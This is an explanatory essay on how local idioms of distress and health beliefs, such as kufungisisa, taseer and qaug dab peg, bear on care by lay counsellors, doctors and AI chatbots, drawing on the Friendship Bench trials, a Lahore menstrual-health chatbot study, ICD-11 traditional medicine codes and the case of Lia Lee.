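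The therapy takes up to six sessions. The first lasts about an hour and has three parts: *kuvhura pfungwa* (opening the mind), *kusimudzira* (uplifting) and *kusimbisa* (strengthening). To open the visitor's mind, the health worker asks questions until the visitor has named their problems, chosen one to work on, found a workable solution and agreed on a plan. A mother who thinks too much about school fees might decide to ask the head teacher for more time to pay. Later sessions build on this plan. After four sessions the visitor can join a support group, where women who have been through the programme share their experiences and crochet bags from recycled plastic to sell.

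The method behind the Shona names is problem-solving therapy, which psychologists developed in the United States and researchers had already found effective in other rich countries. Trainers from London later added another standard technique, encouraging people to resume activities that used to do them good. The therapists, the setting, the names of the stages and much of the wording are local. Patients call the health worker "granny", and she may call them "my son" or "my daughter-in-law".

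The programme bridges rather than adopts, because it uses the visitor's word and lets the visitor choose the goal but doesn't treat thinking as the whole explanation. The health worker asks what the thoughts are about, and people who get worse can still get psychiatric care. If a user writes that they are thinking too much and can't sleep, an assistant could similarly ask what they keep thinking about and help them take a first step on one problem. It should also ask about thoughts of suicide, since 13% of the people who entered the 2016 trial had them.

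Everyday practice is less thorough than the manual prescribes. Between 2010 and 2014, 48% of patients came to the bench only once. Health workers said they spent a long time on solutions in the first session in case the person didn't return. An AI assistant has at least as much reason to do the same.

### The 2016 trial

In *Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention*, Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested the programme at 24 clinics in Harare. They assigned half the clinics to the Friendship Bench and half to "enhanced usual care", which meant a nurse's assessment, brief counselling, information about common mental disorders, and medication or a referral if needed. They picked people at random from the clinic queues and enrolled 573 adults who scored at least 9 on the Shona questionnaire. Most were women, and about 42% had HIV. They excluded people who intended to kill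 themselves or were psychotic, so the results don't apply to those groups.

Hardly any of the participants had come about their mental health. The most common reason for coming was to bring a sick relative, and only four people had come because of depression. But when asked, about three-quarters of the participants listed more than three problems. Physical illness, domestic violence or upheaval, and loss of income were each listed by at least 66%.

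Both groups began with an average score of about 10.5. Six months later, the researchers interviewed 91% of them again.

| Six months later | Friendship Bench | Enhanced usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the Shona questionnaire | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Still scoring 9 or more | 12.7% | 64.0% |
| Symptoms of depression | 13.7% | 49.9% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 12.2% | 48.0% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 2.3% | 12.3% |

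These are very large differences for a talking treatment delivered by people with nine days' training. Antidepressants don't explain them, because more people in the comparison group received a prescription. The results on the American questionnaires for depression and anxiety match those on the Shona one, so the benefit doesn't depend on which questionnaire the researchers used.

There are still reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. The interviewers weren't supposed to know which treatment a clinic offered, but they could see whether it had a bench. Participants reported their own symptoms, and some may have understated them out of gratitude to the grandmothers. The comparison group also did rather badly. In an earlier study in Harare, at most 40% of patients with similar disorders were still ill after a year, although that study measured illness differently and followed people for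 longer.

### Later trials and expansion

The next large test was less encouraging. *Effect of the Friendship Bench Intervention on Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes* (2023) reports a trial at 16 health facilities in the rural district of Bikita that mainly aimed to help people with HIV keep taking their medication. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* lists no benefit after 12 months for medication use, viral suppression, depression or the symptoms on the Shona questionnaire. Poor attendance can't be the reason, since 88% of the patients completed all six sessions.

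HIV itself is an unlikely explanation, because in Harare the programme worked about equally well for people with and without it. The benefits may fade between six months and a year, a period the first trial didn't cover. Rural patients may also have problems, such as a failed harvest, that a plan made in a session can't do much about. The two trials differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

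Zimbabwe put the Friendship Bench into its national mental health plan in 2024. By December 2026 the programme had close to 5,000 grandmothers, as Health Policy Watch reports, and had begun to address loneliness as well as mental disorders. The University of Pennsylvania's *Friendship Bench* lists replications in nine other countries, including Malawi, Vietnam and El Salvador. ABC News' *A bench and a grandmother's ear* reports that New York has put orange benches in Harlem, Brooklyn and the Bronx under a plan that draws on the idea.

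Most of what is known about putting the programme into practice still comes from Zimbabwe, however. *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention*, a systematic review, found seven suitable studies by the end of 2023, all conducted there. They give strong evidence that people in Zimbabwe accept the programme and that clinics can run it. If results from New York show that the benches help people who have never heard of kufungisisa, the word can't be essential, though somebody might still need to find out what New Yorkers call their distress.

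### How much did the Shona words matter?

The Harare trial can't show whether using the Zimbabwean term helped. People at the Friendship Bench clinics got up to six long conversations, text messages, home visits if they missed a session, a support group and a way to earn a little money, any of which could have helped. Chibanda and colleagues say they couldn't separate the effects of the therapy from those of the support group.

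Both groups also answered the questionnaire with its local terms, so those questions can't be the reason one group recovered and the other mostly didn't. And because the researchers chose people from the queue, the trial doesn't show whether a talk about thinking too much brings more people to the bench than a talk about depression would. The term may well be most useful for bringing people in. Patel and colleagues explain that in Zimbabwe "depression" refers almost exclusively to an illness, which patients rarely describe in emotional terms, so few people would recognise themselves in the word.

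A direct test of the term's effect would be fairly simple. The same grandmothers could give everyone the same therapy, using "kufungisisa" with half of the patients and "depression" with the other half. Problem-solving therapy has also succeeded in countries without any Shona terms, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the method.

Other research doesn't fill the gap. Cork, Kaiser and White (2019), in *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions*, searched for studies that had put local idioms to practical use and found 29 papers. Nearly all were about questionnaires, which generally worked well. Only two described a treatment. One was a cognitive behavioural therapy that dealt with *nervios* and *ataque de nervios* in its sessions on catastrophic thoughts. The other was a Korean programme of music, drama and group therapy for venting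 *hahn*, a sorrow or regret closely related to *hwa-byung*, the "fire illness". Neither was the Friendship Bench. The search ended in October 2018, so there may be newer trials, but two treatments is very little evidence for such a common recommendation.

Some places may not have a suitable word. For *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone*, Horn, Sesay and colleagues (2020) interviewed people in several districts and identified 30 signs of distress. The only consistent category was *crase*, which covers psychosis and much else. People had many overlapping terms for milder trouble but didn't agree on their meanings. An assistant that looked for the Sierra Leonean concept of depression would have to invent one.

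The main reason to use a person's own word is therefore to be understood. Nothing in the Harare trial suggests that "kufungisisa" did any harm, and the word is easy to use. But an assistant that uses it without offering practical help has copied the part of the programme with the least evidence.

### Assistants built for one tradition

Some developers have tried to build a tradition into the model itself. Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, a team based in South Africa, did this in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026). They combined cognitive behavioural therapy, which they consider too focused on the individual, with Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of understanding people through their ties to others.

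The researchers adapted behavioural activation, which gets people to do more of what gives them pleasure or purpose, and cognitive restructuring, which helps them question unhelpful thoughts. They reinterpreted both around community, spiritual grounding and connection with others. They then rewrote a set of training dialogues in simpler language, with spiritual references and Ubuntu-based advice, and fine-tuned a model on them. The surface-level changes include greetings such as "Sawubona", titles such as "Mama" and "Tata", and references to the Bible or to ancestors.

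Clinical psychologists both supervised and reviewed the work, so their approval is not an independent check. The team tried the model on case studies prepared with expert input and scored the conversations with UniEval, an automatic measure of dialogue quality, and with further measures of how well the replies followed the therapy and suited the culture. They conclude that the model can hold an empathetic conversation that fits both. The study shows that a model can learn to talk this way, but no users had tried it in real time, so it is not known whether anyone feels better afterwards.

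A more basic difficulty is that the designers decide what matters to users before the users say anything. Many South Africans would welcome a reference to their ancestors, but some Christians would object to one. Advice to turn to the family could be dangerous for someone whose family is the problem, and 70% of the participants in Harare reported domestic violence or upheaval. The grandmothers avoid this because the visitor names the problem first. Forane and colleagues recognise that one app can't suit every culture, but one app can't suit all of South Africa either.

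Kapuriya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Spiritual-LLM*, did something similar with the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. They had GPT-4o write 10,729 replies based on its verses, using commentaries from ISKCON (the Hare Krishna movement), then trained smaller models on those replies. Experts in the scripture checked the replies, and a jury of language models scored the trained models. No patients took part. The best model scored about 16% higher for spiritual insight than before training. Its wording also came much closer to that of the reference replies, but GPT-4o had written those, so this mostly shows that it learned to imitate GPT-4o.

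In this system, whether scripture appears depends on the type of reply, so reassurance may come with a verse but planning usually doesn't. The user's religion has no effect, so a lonely atheist could receive a lesson from the Gita. A user who asks for guidance from the Gita might find such a model very welcome, although ISKCON's reading is only one of several.

University of Toronto's *U of T-led project explores use of AI* describes plans for AI that assists community mental health workers in Bangladesh, whose clients may speak of *manoshik chap*, or "tension". The term has economic, social and spiritual meanings, and those meanings are lost if a model records only "anxiety". A worker remains in the conversation and, if they know the client, can notice the mistake.

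### Does the Friendship Bench use AI?

The Friendship Bench may use AI, but there is no clear evidence that it does. The Borgen Project's *Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench* says that the grandmothers now use digital tools to reach more people, which could mean only phones and messaging. MIT Solve's *The e-Friendship Bench, digital mental health therapy*, an undated proposal, would have AI screen people through a mobile app with the Shona questionnaire and send them to counselling or self-help material according to their scores. It says automation would "take out the human element" and so remove the limit on how many people the programme can screen.

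Adding up 14 answers doesn't require AI, and the score alone is a poor basis for deciding what someone needs. At the cut-off used in the trial, the questionnaire flags about 27% of people who have no disorder. On the bench, a health worker who has heard about the unpaid school fees can give someone flagged by mistake some advice and send them home.

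## Hot and cold medicines: a menstrual health chatbot in Pakistan

The grandmothers in Harare know what their visitors mean by "thinking too much" because they use the phrase themselves. People who build a chatbot have to guess which words its users will choose, and they will miss some. *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Lahore whose team missed one, although three of its four members had grown up in Pakistan and they had asked young women what they wanted to know.

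### From workshops to WhatsApp

Pakistan's national curriculum leaves out sexual and reproductive health, so girls learn about periods mainly from their mothers and other relatives. Some hear that they shouldn't bathe while they are bleeding, or that sanitary pads will harm their fertility. The researchers held six workshops with 30 students, aged 18 to 22, at a public women's college in a poor and conservative part of the city. They often began by admitting to a myth they had once believed, which tended to start debates, for instance about whether to avoid "hot" or "cold" foods during a period.

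The students also tried ChatGPT. When one of them asked about period pain, it suggested lying under a tree or upside down, which was little use to women without private outdoor space. The researchers saw a more serious problem when they asked about a local belief that "filthy blood" can stay inside the body. One reply said the blood is usually clean and leaves no impurity behind. Another advised seeing a doctor if filthy blood remained inside, treating the myth as a medical possibility.

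To make their own chatbot more consistent, the researchers collected 47 questions and myths, and a senior gynaecologist checked and answered them. They then used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the stored answers closest to a user's message and adds them to the model's prompt. They instructed the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to keep to menstrual health, avoid jargon, write no more than 120 words and adapt its advice to local beliefs and practices.

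They put the chatbot on WhatsApp because Pakistani phone companies sell cheap data packages that cover WhatsApp but not Google. Most of the students typed Urdu in the Latin alphabet and mixed in English, so the team also trained a small classifier to keep the replies in the user's language. Seven students tested the system for a week, and then 13 women used it for two weeks and exchanged 403 messages with it.

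The women asked about cramps, late periods, diet and pads, and also about subjects nobody had raised in the workshops, such as pregnancy, menopause and urinary infections. Some argued with the answers. When the chatbot told one woman that she could take a painkiller for period pain, she objected that some doctors advise against it. The chatbot explained that such warnings are generally about overuse. Another woman said in her interview that she had just taken medicine for period pain for the first time. The researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations throughout and found no harmful or medically inaccurate replies.

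### The dental medicine

One user asked whether medicines taken during dental treatment could make her period heavier. The chatbot answered that certain drugs may affect clotting. She then asked, "Is dental treatment medicine warm, that's why it causes bleeding?" She was referring to *taseer*, a hot or cold quality that many Pakistanis believe every food and medicine has, whatever its temperature. The chatbot took "warm" literally, told her that medicines are not warm, and repeated its point about side effects.

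This reply contained no medical errors, but it answered a question she hadn't asked. It also didn't acknowledge that her explanation and the chatbot's both included the medicine as a possible cause of the bleeding and differed only on how the medicine might cause it.

Shahnawaz and colleagues think the reply may have undermined her trust by dismissing her concern. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of it. None of the 13 women complained of an inappropriate answer when interviewed, although they may have held back out of politeness because their interviewers had built the chatbot.

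The instruction to adapt to local beliefs clearly wasn't enough, and the stored questions probably didn't help. A few mention cold drinks or cold water, but none is about whether a medicine is warm, even though hot and cold foods had come up in the workshops. The idea of taseer was very likely in GPT-4o's training text. If so, this is another case where a model could have explained a framing if asked about it but didn't recognise it in a user's question. A newer model might do better, and a single exchange doesn't show how often GPT-4o would have made the same mistake.

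### Taseer and the four humours

People in Pakistan classify foods and medicines as *garam* (hot) or *thandi* (cold) by their *taseer*, or effect on the body, rather than their temperature. A boiled egg straight from the fridge is still garam. People expect eggs and meat, which are garam, to make bleeding worse, and yogurt and cucumber, which are thandi, to cool the body.

Similar ideas exist in much of the world, and many of them belong to humoral medicine, which holds that the body contains four fluids, or humours. Blood is hot and moist, phlegm cold and moist, yellow bile hot and dry, and black bile cold and dry. *Traditional food taboos and practices during pregnancy, postpartum recovery, and infant care*, a study of Zulu women that also reviews food rules elsewhere, explains that humoral medicine attributes illness to an imbalance between the humours and treats it by restoring the balance,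 so someone with too much heat should eat cold things and avoid hot ones. Greek doctors developed the theory, and it survives in South Asia as Unani medicine, whose name means "Greek".

The advice changes with the state of the body. *What stops us from eating*, a study in rural Punjab, found that women chose cold foods such as lassi, oranges and cucumber for the first six months of pregnancy, when they believed the body was already producing heat. In the last three months they turned to hot foods such as clarified butter and dried dates. One mother said these help with delivery.

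Much of this is harmless. A doctor wouldn't object to yogurt and cucumber during a period, but would have no reason to expect them to reduce the bleeding. The rules become harmful when they exclude something a person needs. A woman with heavy periods loses iron, and meat is one of the best sources of it. One of the mothers in Punjab wanted to eat more protein, but her mother-in-law wouldn't let her because a birth attendant had said that hot foods could cause a miscarriage.

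The risks are less obvious with medicines. Someone who considers an antibiotic too hot might stop taking it early or take it with yogurt to offset the heat. Yogurt makes little difference to amoxicillin, but its calcium reduces how much tetracycline the body absorbs.

Hot and cold may sometimes correspond to something biological. *Academic history, domains and distribution of the hot-cold system in Mexico* lists whether "hot" plants share any biological characteristics among the questions researchers still need to explore. One difficulty is that people classify things differently in different places. A mother in Punjab named yogurt and lentils as cooling foods, but the review in the Zulu study lists both among the hot foods that pregnant women in some Asian countries avoid.

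In other places, words like "hot" and "cold" refer to temperature. *Foods tabooed for pregnant women in Abala district of Afar region, Ethiopia* reports that women there avoid "cool" foods, meaning milk, meat and other foods that haven't just been heated. Doctors would partly agree, because heating raw milk kills bacteria that can harm a pregnancy. A chatbot that assumed these women were talking about taseer would make the opposite mistake to the Lahore chatbot's.

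### Four replies to the same question

The following replies to the woman's second question are invented examples, one for each way of responding to an unfamiliar framing. Nobody has tested them with users.

A reply that translates could be: "You're describing a side effect. Some medicines, such as aspirin, slow clotting and can make a period heavier, but most antibiotics don't. You can check the leaflet in the packet, and it's best to ask your dentist before you stop taking anything."

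This reply is accurate, and the advice about the dentist could keep her from abandoning an antibiotic. But she already knew about clotting from the previous answer, and she still doesn't know what the chatbot makes of her idea. She might read the leaflet and give up eggs as well. The reply wouldn't offend her, but it doesn't show that the chatbot understood her.

A reply that adopts her framing could be: "Yes, strong medicines are often garam, and too much heat can make a period heavier. Eat cooling foods such as yogurt and cucumber, and avoid eggs and meat until the bleeding settles."

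She might like this answer best, at least at first. But it is wrong about the cause, and following it would mean avoiding iron while losing more blood than usual. It could also lead her to take yogurt with an antibiotic that shouldn't be combined with it. She might stop trusting the answer if she checked it on Google, as several women in the study did with the chatbot's answers. If she asked her grandmother instead, the mistake could easily go uncorrected.

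An assistant could connect the two ways of classifying medicines by replying, "If you mean garam in its taseer, many people would explain it that way. Doctors don't divide medicines into garam and thandi, but they find that some, such as aspirin, can make bleeding heavier by slowing clotting. So you may be right that the medicine is the cause. There's no need to give up eggs or meat, which contain iron."

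The chatbot adopts her word while keeping to the medical facts, and it tells her which part of her idea a doctor would accept. The main risk is that she merges the two explanations and concludes that garam things slow clotting. She may then keep avoiding eggs, which the sentence about iron is meant to prevent. The reply is still rather general because it doesn't establish what she took. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller after dental work, tends to make periods lighter.

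The chatbot could ask, "Do you mean garam in its taseer? What is the medicine called, and how much heavier is your period than usual? Have you changed what you eat, or thought about stopping the medicine?"

These questions contain no claims that could be wrong, and her answers would be more useful than anything in the other replies. They also show that the chatbot has understood the word. But she has asked twice and would still have no answer. Six of the 13 women shared their phones with a mother or sister, so she may not have long to talk.

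The best reply would give the bridge and then ask two of these questions, the ones about the name of the medicine and how much she is bleeding. If she is soaking through a pad every hour or feels faint, she needs a doctor that day, whatever the cause.

Shahnawaz and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call "epistemic bridging". When a user blames period pain on dirty blood, for example, the chatbot should first acknowledge that the pain is real and then explain the role of prostaglandins, chemicals that make the womb contract. They warn that a correction may hide the urgency of a problem if it is too gentle, or shame the user if it is too blunt. They also want clinicians to check chat logs for terms the chatbot has misunderstood. This would probably have caught "warm", but it means that strangers read intimate messages. One participant said her questions would depend on the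 reader's gender.

### Two diagnoses for one patient

The World Health Organization (WHO) formally keeps two sets of categories side by side. Its current disease manual, ICD-11, came into effect in January 2022 with a supplementary chapter on traditional medicine. The chapter's first module covers diagnoses from traditions that began in ancient China and are now also common in Japan and Korea. In *Incorporation of complementary and traditional medicine in ICD-11*, Reddy and Fan (2022) count 150 disorders and 196 patterns in this module. A disorder is a named disease, such as "wheezing disorder". A pattern is an imbalance that the practitioner infers from signs such as the pulse and the tongue. Some patterns are types of heat or cold, though a Chinese heat pattern isn't the same thing as a garam food.

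In February 2025 the WHO released a second module, for the South Asian systems of Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani. It has 529 categories, according to Punjab Kesari's *WHO's ICD-11 introduces Module for Traditional Medicine* (2025). In principle, a clinic in Lahore could now record a Unani practitioner's diagnosis next to a gynaecologist's.

In dual coding, the practitioner enters a code for the conventional diagnosis and adds one for the traditional diagnosis. In an example from Reddy and Fan, a patient with painful periods is given GA34.3 for dysmenorrhoea and SF57 for the pattern "Liver Qi stagnation". The second code isn't a translation of the first, because two patients with the same conventional diagnosis may have different patterns, and patients with the same pattern may have different diseases. Reddy and Fan pair asthma with both wheezing disorder and "turbid phlegm accumulation in the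 lung".

Countries can choose whether to use the chapter, and no one may use it to report causes of death. The draft *Traditional Medicine Coding Guidelines* (2018) would have allowed practitioners to enter a traditional code alone, but WHO's *ICD-11 for Mortality and Morbidity Statistics* (2022) tells them always to include a conventional one. This is a valuable safeguard because the practitioner has to name a conventional condition even if the patient came for a problem with her Qi.

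Many scientists objected to the chapter. EASAC and FEAM, two associations of European academies of science and medicine, warned in 2019 that it includes diagnostic methods that have not been adequately validated and may never be. They expected it to mislead patients and doctors and to increase pressure on public health systems to pay for unproven treatments. Scientific American's editorial *The World Health Organization Gives the Nod to Traditional Chinese Medicine* argued that listing traditional Chinese remedies equates them with medicines that have passed clinical trials. The chapter lists diagnoses rather than remedies, but a diagnosis usually comes with a treatment.

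In reply, WHO spokesperson Christian Lindmeier told The World that the chapter is "not an endorsement of the scientific validity" of any practice (*Chinese medicine is getting WHO recognition. Some doctors are alarmed*, 2019). He called it a tool for counting and comparing conditions, which would let researchers find out whether the treatments are safe and effective. Another spokesman, Tarik Jasarevic, said that traditional diagnoses are poorly documented or not documented at all (Citizen Digital, *Does Chinese medicine work?*).

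The WHO has a good reason to count visits to traditional practitioners. Millions of people see them, and researchers can't easily find out which patients get better or worse if nobody records the visits. But the WHO's own rules weaken the claim that a listing implies nothing. *ICD-11 Implementation* (WHO, 2025) says that including a category depends partly on "sufficient evidence that a health condition exists", so a reader could reasonably conclude that such evidence exists for Liver Qi stagnation. Supporters have also treated the listing as an endorsement. Punjab Kesari reports that when the South Asian module came out, India's ministry for traditional medicine announced that the module would boost the status of these systems.

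Even for counting, the codes are useful only if practitioners assign them consistently. Hanaoka, Miyamori and Ogawa‐Ochiai (2026), in *Duagnosis*, cite a study in which three specialists in Kampo, Japan's traditional herbal medicine, classified the same patients. Their agreement was 0.71 on whether a patient had a deficiency or an excess, but only 0.25 on patterns of qi, blood and fluid, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The specialists worked from questionnaires with some pulse and abdominal findings hidden, so they might have agreed more often if they had examined the patients. In *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and data gaps in traditional medicine*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2025) support the chapter but accept that researchers must show the codes are valid before anyone relies on them to compare countries.

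Hanaoka and colleagues want doctors to use both systems on equal terms, each with its own rules of evidence, except that the doctor must first rule out urgent disease. A patient who is always cold may fit a Kampo pattern and still need a thyroid test. The same order would suit a chatbot that recognises taseer.

The WHO keeps its disclaimer in a separate document, but a chatbot can't, because the woman in Lahore would see only the reply on her phone. If the chatbot uses the word "garam", it has to tell her in the same reply that doctors don't classify medicines that way.

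## Epilepsy or soul loss: the treatment of Lia Lee

When Foua Yang gave birth at the county hospital in Merced, California, in July 1982, the staff offered her ice water. This surprised her, because many Hmong believe that cold foods after a birth make the blood congeal in the womb. She had hot drinks instead, and ate the rice and chicken that her husband, Nao Kao Lee, cooked at home. That difference was harmless, but the family's disagreement with the hospital over their daughter Lia's epilepsy lasted for years and did a great deal of harm. The journalist Anne Fadiman, who came to know both the parents and the doctors, tells the story in *The Spirit Catches You and You Fall Down* (1997), which became required reading at many American medical schools.

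The Hmong are a mountain people, and many lived in Laos until the communists took power in 1975. The new government persecuted the Hmong because the CIA had recruited Hmong fighters, and about 150,000 fled. The Lees reached the United States in 1980. They spoke no English and could not read English or Hmong.

### Two explanations of the same seizures

When Lia was about three months old, her sister Yer slammed the front door. Almost at once Lia lost consciousness, her eyes turned upward and her arms flung above her. Her parents concluded that the noise had frightened her soul out of her body. They called the illness *qaug dab peg*, "the spirit catches you and you fall down", after the *dab*, a spirit that steals souls. Dictionaries translate the phrase as "epilepsy", which is accurate about the symptoms but leaves out the illness's prestige among the Hmong. Hmong people with seizures often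 become shamans, so the Lees were worried about their daughter but a little proud.

Kleinman's five topics are a convenient way to compare the parents' explanatory model with the doctors'.

| Topic | Lia's parents | Her doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A fright, and a spirit | Unknown, as in about seven in ten cases |
| Onset | The slammed door | Repeated seizures in her first months |
| What is going wrong | Her soul is lost | Brain cells are misfiring |
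| Likely course | She may recover, or become a shaman | Long seizures may damage her brain or kill her |
| Treatment | Ceremonies and herbs, with a little medicine | Anticonvulsant drugs every day, for years |

On Kleinman's rough scale, these models would score close to the maximum of 10 for disagreement. But the total doesn't show which differences endangered Lia. The doctors needed her to take the drugs, though they didn't need to win the argument about the spirit, and their tests had found no other cause to offer instead.

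Lia's parents weren't opposed to drugs in principle. In a refugee camp in Thailand, they had taken three sick children to the hospital and also moved out of their hut because a dead person was buried beneath it. All three children recovered. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland, reviewing the book, quotes Lia's father as saying that "a little medicine and a little neeb" had been good for her. A *neeb* is a healing spirit, and he was referring to the shaman's ceremony. He thought too much medicine would weaken the ceremony's effect. So the two sides could have agreed to combine the treatments, and their conflict was over how much medicine Lia should take and for how long.

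Hardly anyone at the hospital knew this. Fadiman interviewed about forty doctors, nurses and county employees who had dealt with the family, and only one, the social worker Jeanine Hilt, had asked the parents what they thought caused the seizures. Peggy Philp, one of Lia's two main paediatricians, found the mother's answers so strange that she thought her "either very stupid or a loonybird".

### Twenty-three changes of prescription

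The hospital first missed Lia's epilepsy because of timing and language, not beliefs about spirits. In October and November 1982, the Lees carried her to the emergency room after seizures that had stopped by the time they arrived, and the hospital had no interpreter. The doctors saw a baby with a congested chest, prescribed an antibiotic and sent her home. Her father signed instructions that he couldn't read. On the third visit, in March 1983, she was still convulsing, and a cousin who spoke some English had come along. Dan Murphy, a trainee doctor, diagnosed epilepsy, five months after her seizures began.

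Over the next four years Philp and her husband, Neil Ernst, tried to control the seizures with four anticonvulsants in different combinations. Lia's prescriptions, which also included antibiotics and other medicines, changed 23 times. Some drugs came as pink or red liquids and others as white tablets, and at one point her parents had to cut four kinds of adult tablet into fractions, crush them and hide them in food twice a day. They had to give some medicines only when Lia had a fever, but they couldn't read a thermometer. Visiting nurses tried to help with coloured stickers, charts, and calendars with the pills taped to them.

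The parents also objected to the drugs themselves. They thought Dilantin changed Lia's spirit and made her wild. The wildness was real, but Fadiman says they blamed the wrong drug. Phenobarbital, which Lia was also taking, can cause hyperactivity. Dilantin's own side effects can include swollen gums and hair growth all over the body. By April 1984, Lia's father believed the medicines were causing her seizures. Her mother told Murphy that nobody should have to take a medicine forever, probably because the only Western drugs she had known in Asia were antibiotics that worked within days.

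Lia's parents adjusted the treatment themselves. They stopped some drugs, reduced others, and once doubled a dose of phenobarbital because they liked its effects. The double dose left Lia dazed and staggering. The doctors could no longer interpret her blood tests. If she had a seizure with too little of a drug in her blood, they couldn't tell whether the drug had failed or she hadn't taken it.

In January 1984 Lia had her worst seizure yet. Murphy gave her so much phenobarbital to end it that she stopped breathing, and he had to put a tube down her throat. He recorded that her parents had stopped her medication three months earlier because she was doing well. A doctor at the next hospital, with a different relative interpreting, wrote that she had been without it for one week because the prescription had run out. Two months later Philp noted that Lia had lost the few words she used to say.

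In May 1985 Ernst reported the parents to the authorities for neglect, warning that Lia risked brain damage or death, and a court ordered her removal. She spent about a year in foster care. According to *Section Two*, a set of reading notes on the book, Hilt worked with the parents until they showed during several overnight visits that they could give the drugs properly. Lia then went home.

Ernst had good medical grounds for alarm, but he hadn't tried every alternative before going to court. *Doctors Within Borders* (Nicol, 2012) points out that he had refused to simplify the prescriptions, even if that would have made the parents more likely to follow them. He thought a Hmong child deserved the same standard of care as a middle-class American one. The principle is admirable, but it compares treatments as prescribed rather than as Lia received them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the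 best combination of drugs prevents 90% of seizures and a single drug prevents 70%. If the parents give the combination only half the time, it prevents about 45%, so the single drug given every day would protect her better.

### The final seizure

Just before Thanksgiving in 1986, when Lia was four, she had a seizure that lasted about two hours. The hospital in Merced stabilised her and sent her to a children's hospital in Fresno, where she arrived in the middle of another seizure. LitCharts' *The Spirit Catches You and You Fall Down*, a study guide to the book, gives her temperature as 104.9°F (40.5°C). She was in septic shock, caused by a bacterial infection in her blood. A specialist worked for twelve hours and saved her life, but she never regained consciousness.

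Lia's neurologist in Fresno, Dr Hutchinson, told Fadiman he thought septic shock had caused the damage and the doses her parents had missed earlier had played no part, as LitCharts recounts. Depakene, the anticonvulsant he and his colleagues had prescribed, might even have contributed by weakening Lia's resistance to the infection. He asked Fadiman to tell the staff in Merced that "the family didn't do this to the kid. We did." Ernst and Philp reviewed their notes and agreed that Depakene might have been involved.

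That is one specialist's judgement after the event, and nobody can now check it. The Los Angeles Times' *Lia Lee dies at 30; figure in cultural dispute over epilepsy treatment* (2012) attributes her condition to both epilepsy and sepsis. His view also doesn't rule out that the missed doses contributed to the earlier harm. Lia's worst seizure before 1986 came while she was off her medication, and her speech declined soon afterwards. But Philp thought her epilepsy was far more severe than most, and a child with epilepsy that severe may have long seizures even with perfect treatment.

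Murphy thought Ernst would probably have recognized the infection in a child without Lia's history, but at that hospital "Lia was her seizures". The epilepsy diagnosis was correct, but it may have kept good doctors from noticing what else was wrong.

The doctors expected Lia to die within days. Her family took her home, fed and washed her, and had a shaman sacrifice a pig for her about twice a year. She lived until August 2012, when she died of pneumonia at 30. The family, who had long since forgiven her doctors, invited them to the funeral.

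### Was it a clash of cultures?

Fadiman blames neither side for what happened to Lia and attributes it to misunderstanding between two cultures. Many clinicians learned from her book to ask about beliefs they would once have ignored. Some anthropologists think they also learned the wrong lesson from it. Janelle Taylor criticised the book for presenting culture as fixed, and Jenks (2011) describes a wider complaint that training clinicians about culture ends up blaming patients' "difference" for their poor health. Parts of the book are open to this criticism. Fadiman writes that the Hmong "do not like to take orders" and would rather die than surrender, as if that explained why Lia's parents did not give her drugs as prescribed. They were worried about side effects, and American parents who read English also stop giving drugs for that reason.

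Fadiman's own evidence shows how much language and poverty contributed to the problems with Lia's treatment. Lia's mother once went to the hospital for a blood test but couldn't find the laboratory or explain why she had come, so she went home. The family missed another appointment because they couldn't find their card for Medi-Cal, California's public insurance. With an interpreter in the emergency room in 1982, doctors might have diagnosed Lia's epilepsy five months earlier.

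An interpreter wouldn't have settled everything. One nurse explained all three drugs to Lia's mother through an interpreter, and the mother still decided to give less Dilantin than the doctors had ordered. Fadiman also tells of Arnie Vang, a two-year-old boy in Fresno whose parents had attended American high schools. They agreed to surgery for his testicular cancer but refused further chemotherapy when it made their healthy-looking son vomit and lose his hair. Poor English can't explain that refusal, and the side effects are enough to explain it without a Hmong theory of the soul.

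Kleinman and Benson conclude that ignoring culture did real damage in Lia's case, but that addressing it wouldn't have brought an easy solution. Murphy was more pessimistic, and thought the Lees would have kept their opinion even if the hospital had sent them to medical school. He may have been right about their opinion of the soul, but the Lees didn't have to give it up to treat Lia. With Hilt's help they learned to give the drugs properly, and neurologists eventually replaced all the earlier anticonvulsants with Depakene. If both changes had come sooner, Lia might have missed far fewer doses.

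### What to negotiate and what to insist on

Fadiman answered Kleinman's eight questions as she thought the Lees would have, then showed Kleinman the answers and asked what he would have told the doctors. His first suggestion was to drop the word "compliance", because it assumes that one side gives the orders. *Bridging the Cultural Gap* (2008) quotes him: "You don't want a command from a general, you want a colloquy." His second was to replace coercion with mediation by a member of the Hmong community or an anthropologist. The doctors would decide what they couldn't give up and compromise on the rest. His third was to recognise that medicine also has a culture, with its own interests and biases. Ernst's insistence on equal treatment, for example, came from his values and not from any finding about epilepsy.

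Another Merced doctor, John Aleman, managed a negotiation like this almost by accident. He needed repeated blood samples from a Hmong baby with severe jaundice, but the parents believed that the body can't replace lost blood. Aleman explained that it can, and poured a little water into a teaspoon to show how small the samples were. The parents threatened to kill themselves if he took any more blood. He then asked his interpreter what to do, and the interpreter rang a Hmong leader, who rang the head of the clan, who rang the baby's grandfather, who rang the father. In Fadiman's account, the parents agreed to the tests without anyone having to convince them that the body makes new blood, and the baby recovered.

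Arnie's doctor called the child protection agency, and police took the boy from his mother by force. She picked up a gun and threatened to kill herself and her two daughters. After the police brought him back, the doctor gave one more cycle of chemotherapy and agreed to skip the last two, although the standard protocol called for them. Arnie was still in remission when Fadiman wrote, but his survival doesn't show that the skipped cycles were unnecessary. Still, taking him by force had nearly led to three deaths, and the compromise at least got him part of the treatment.

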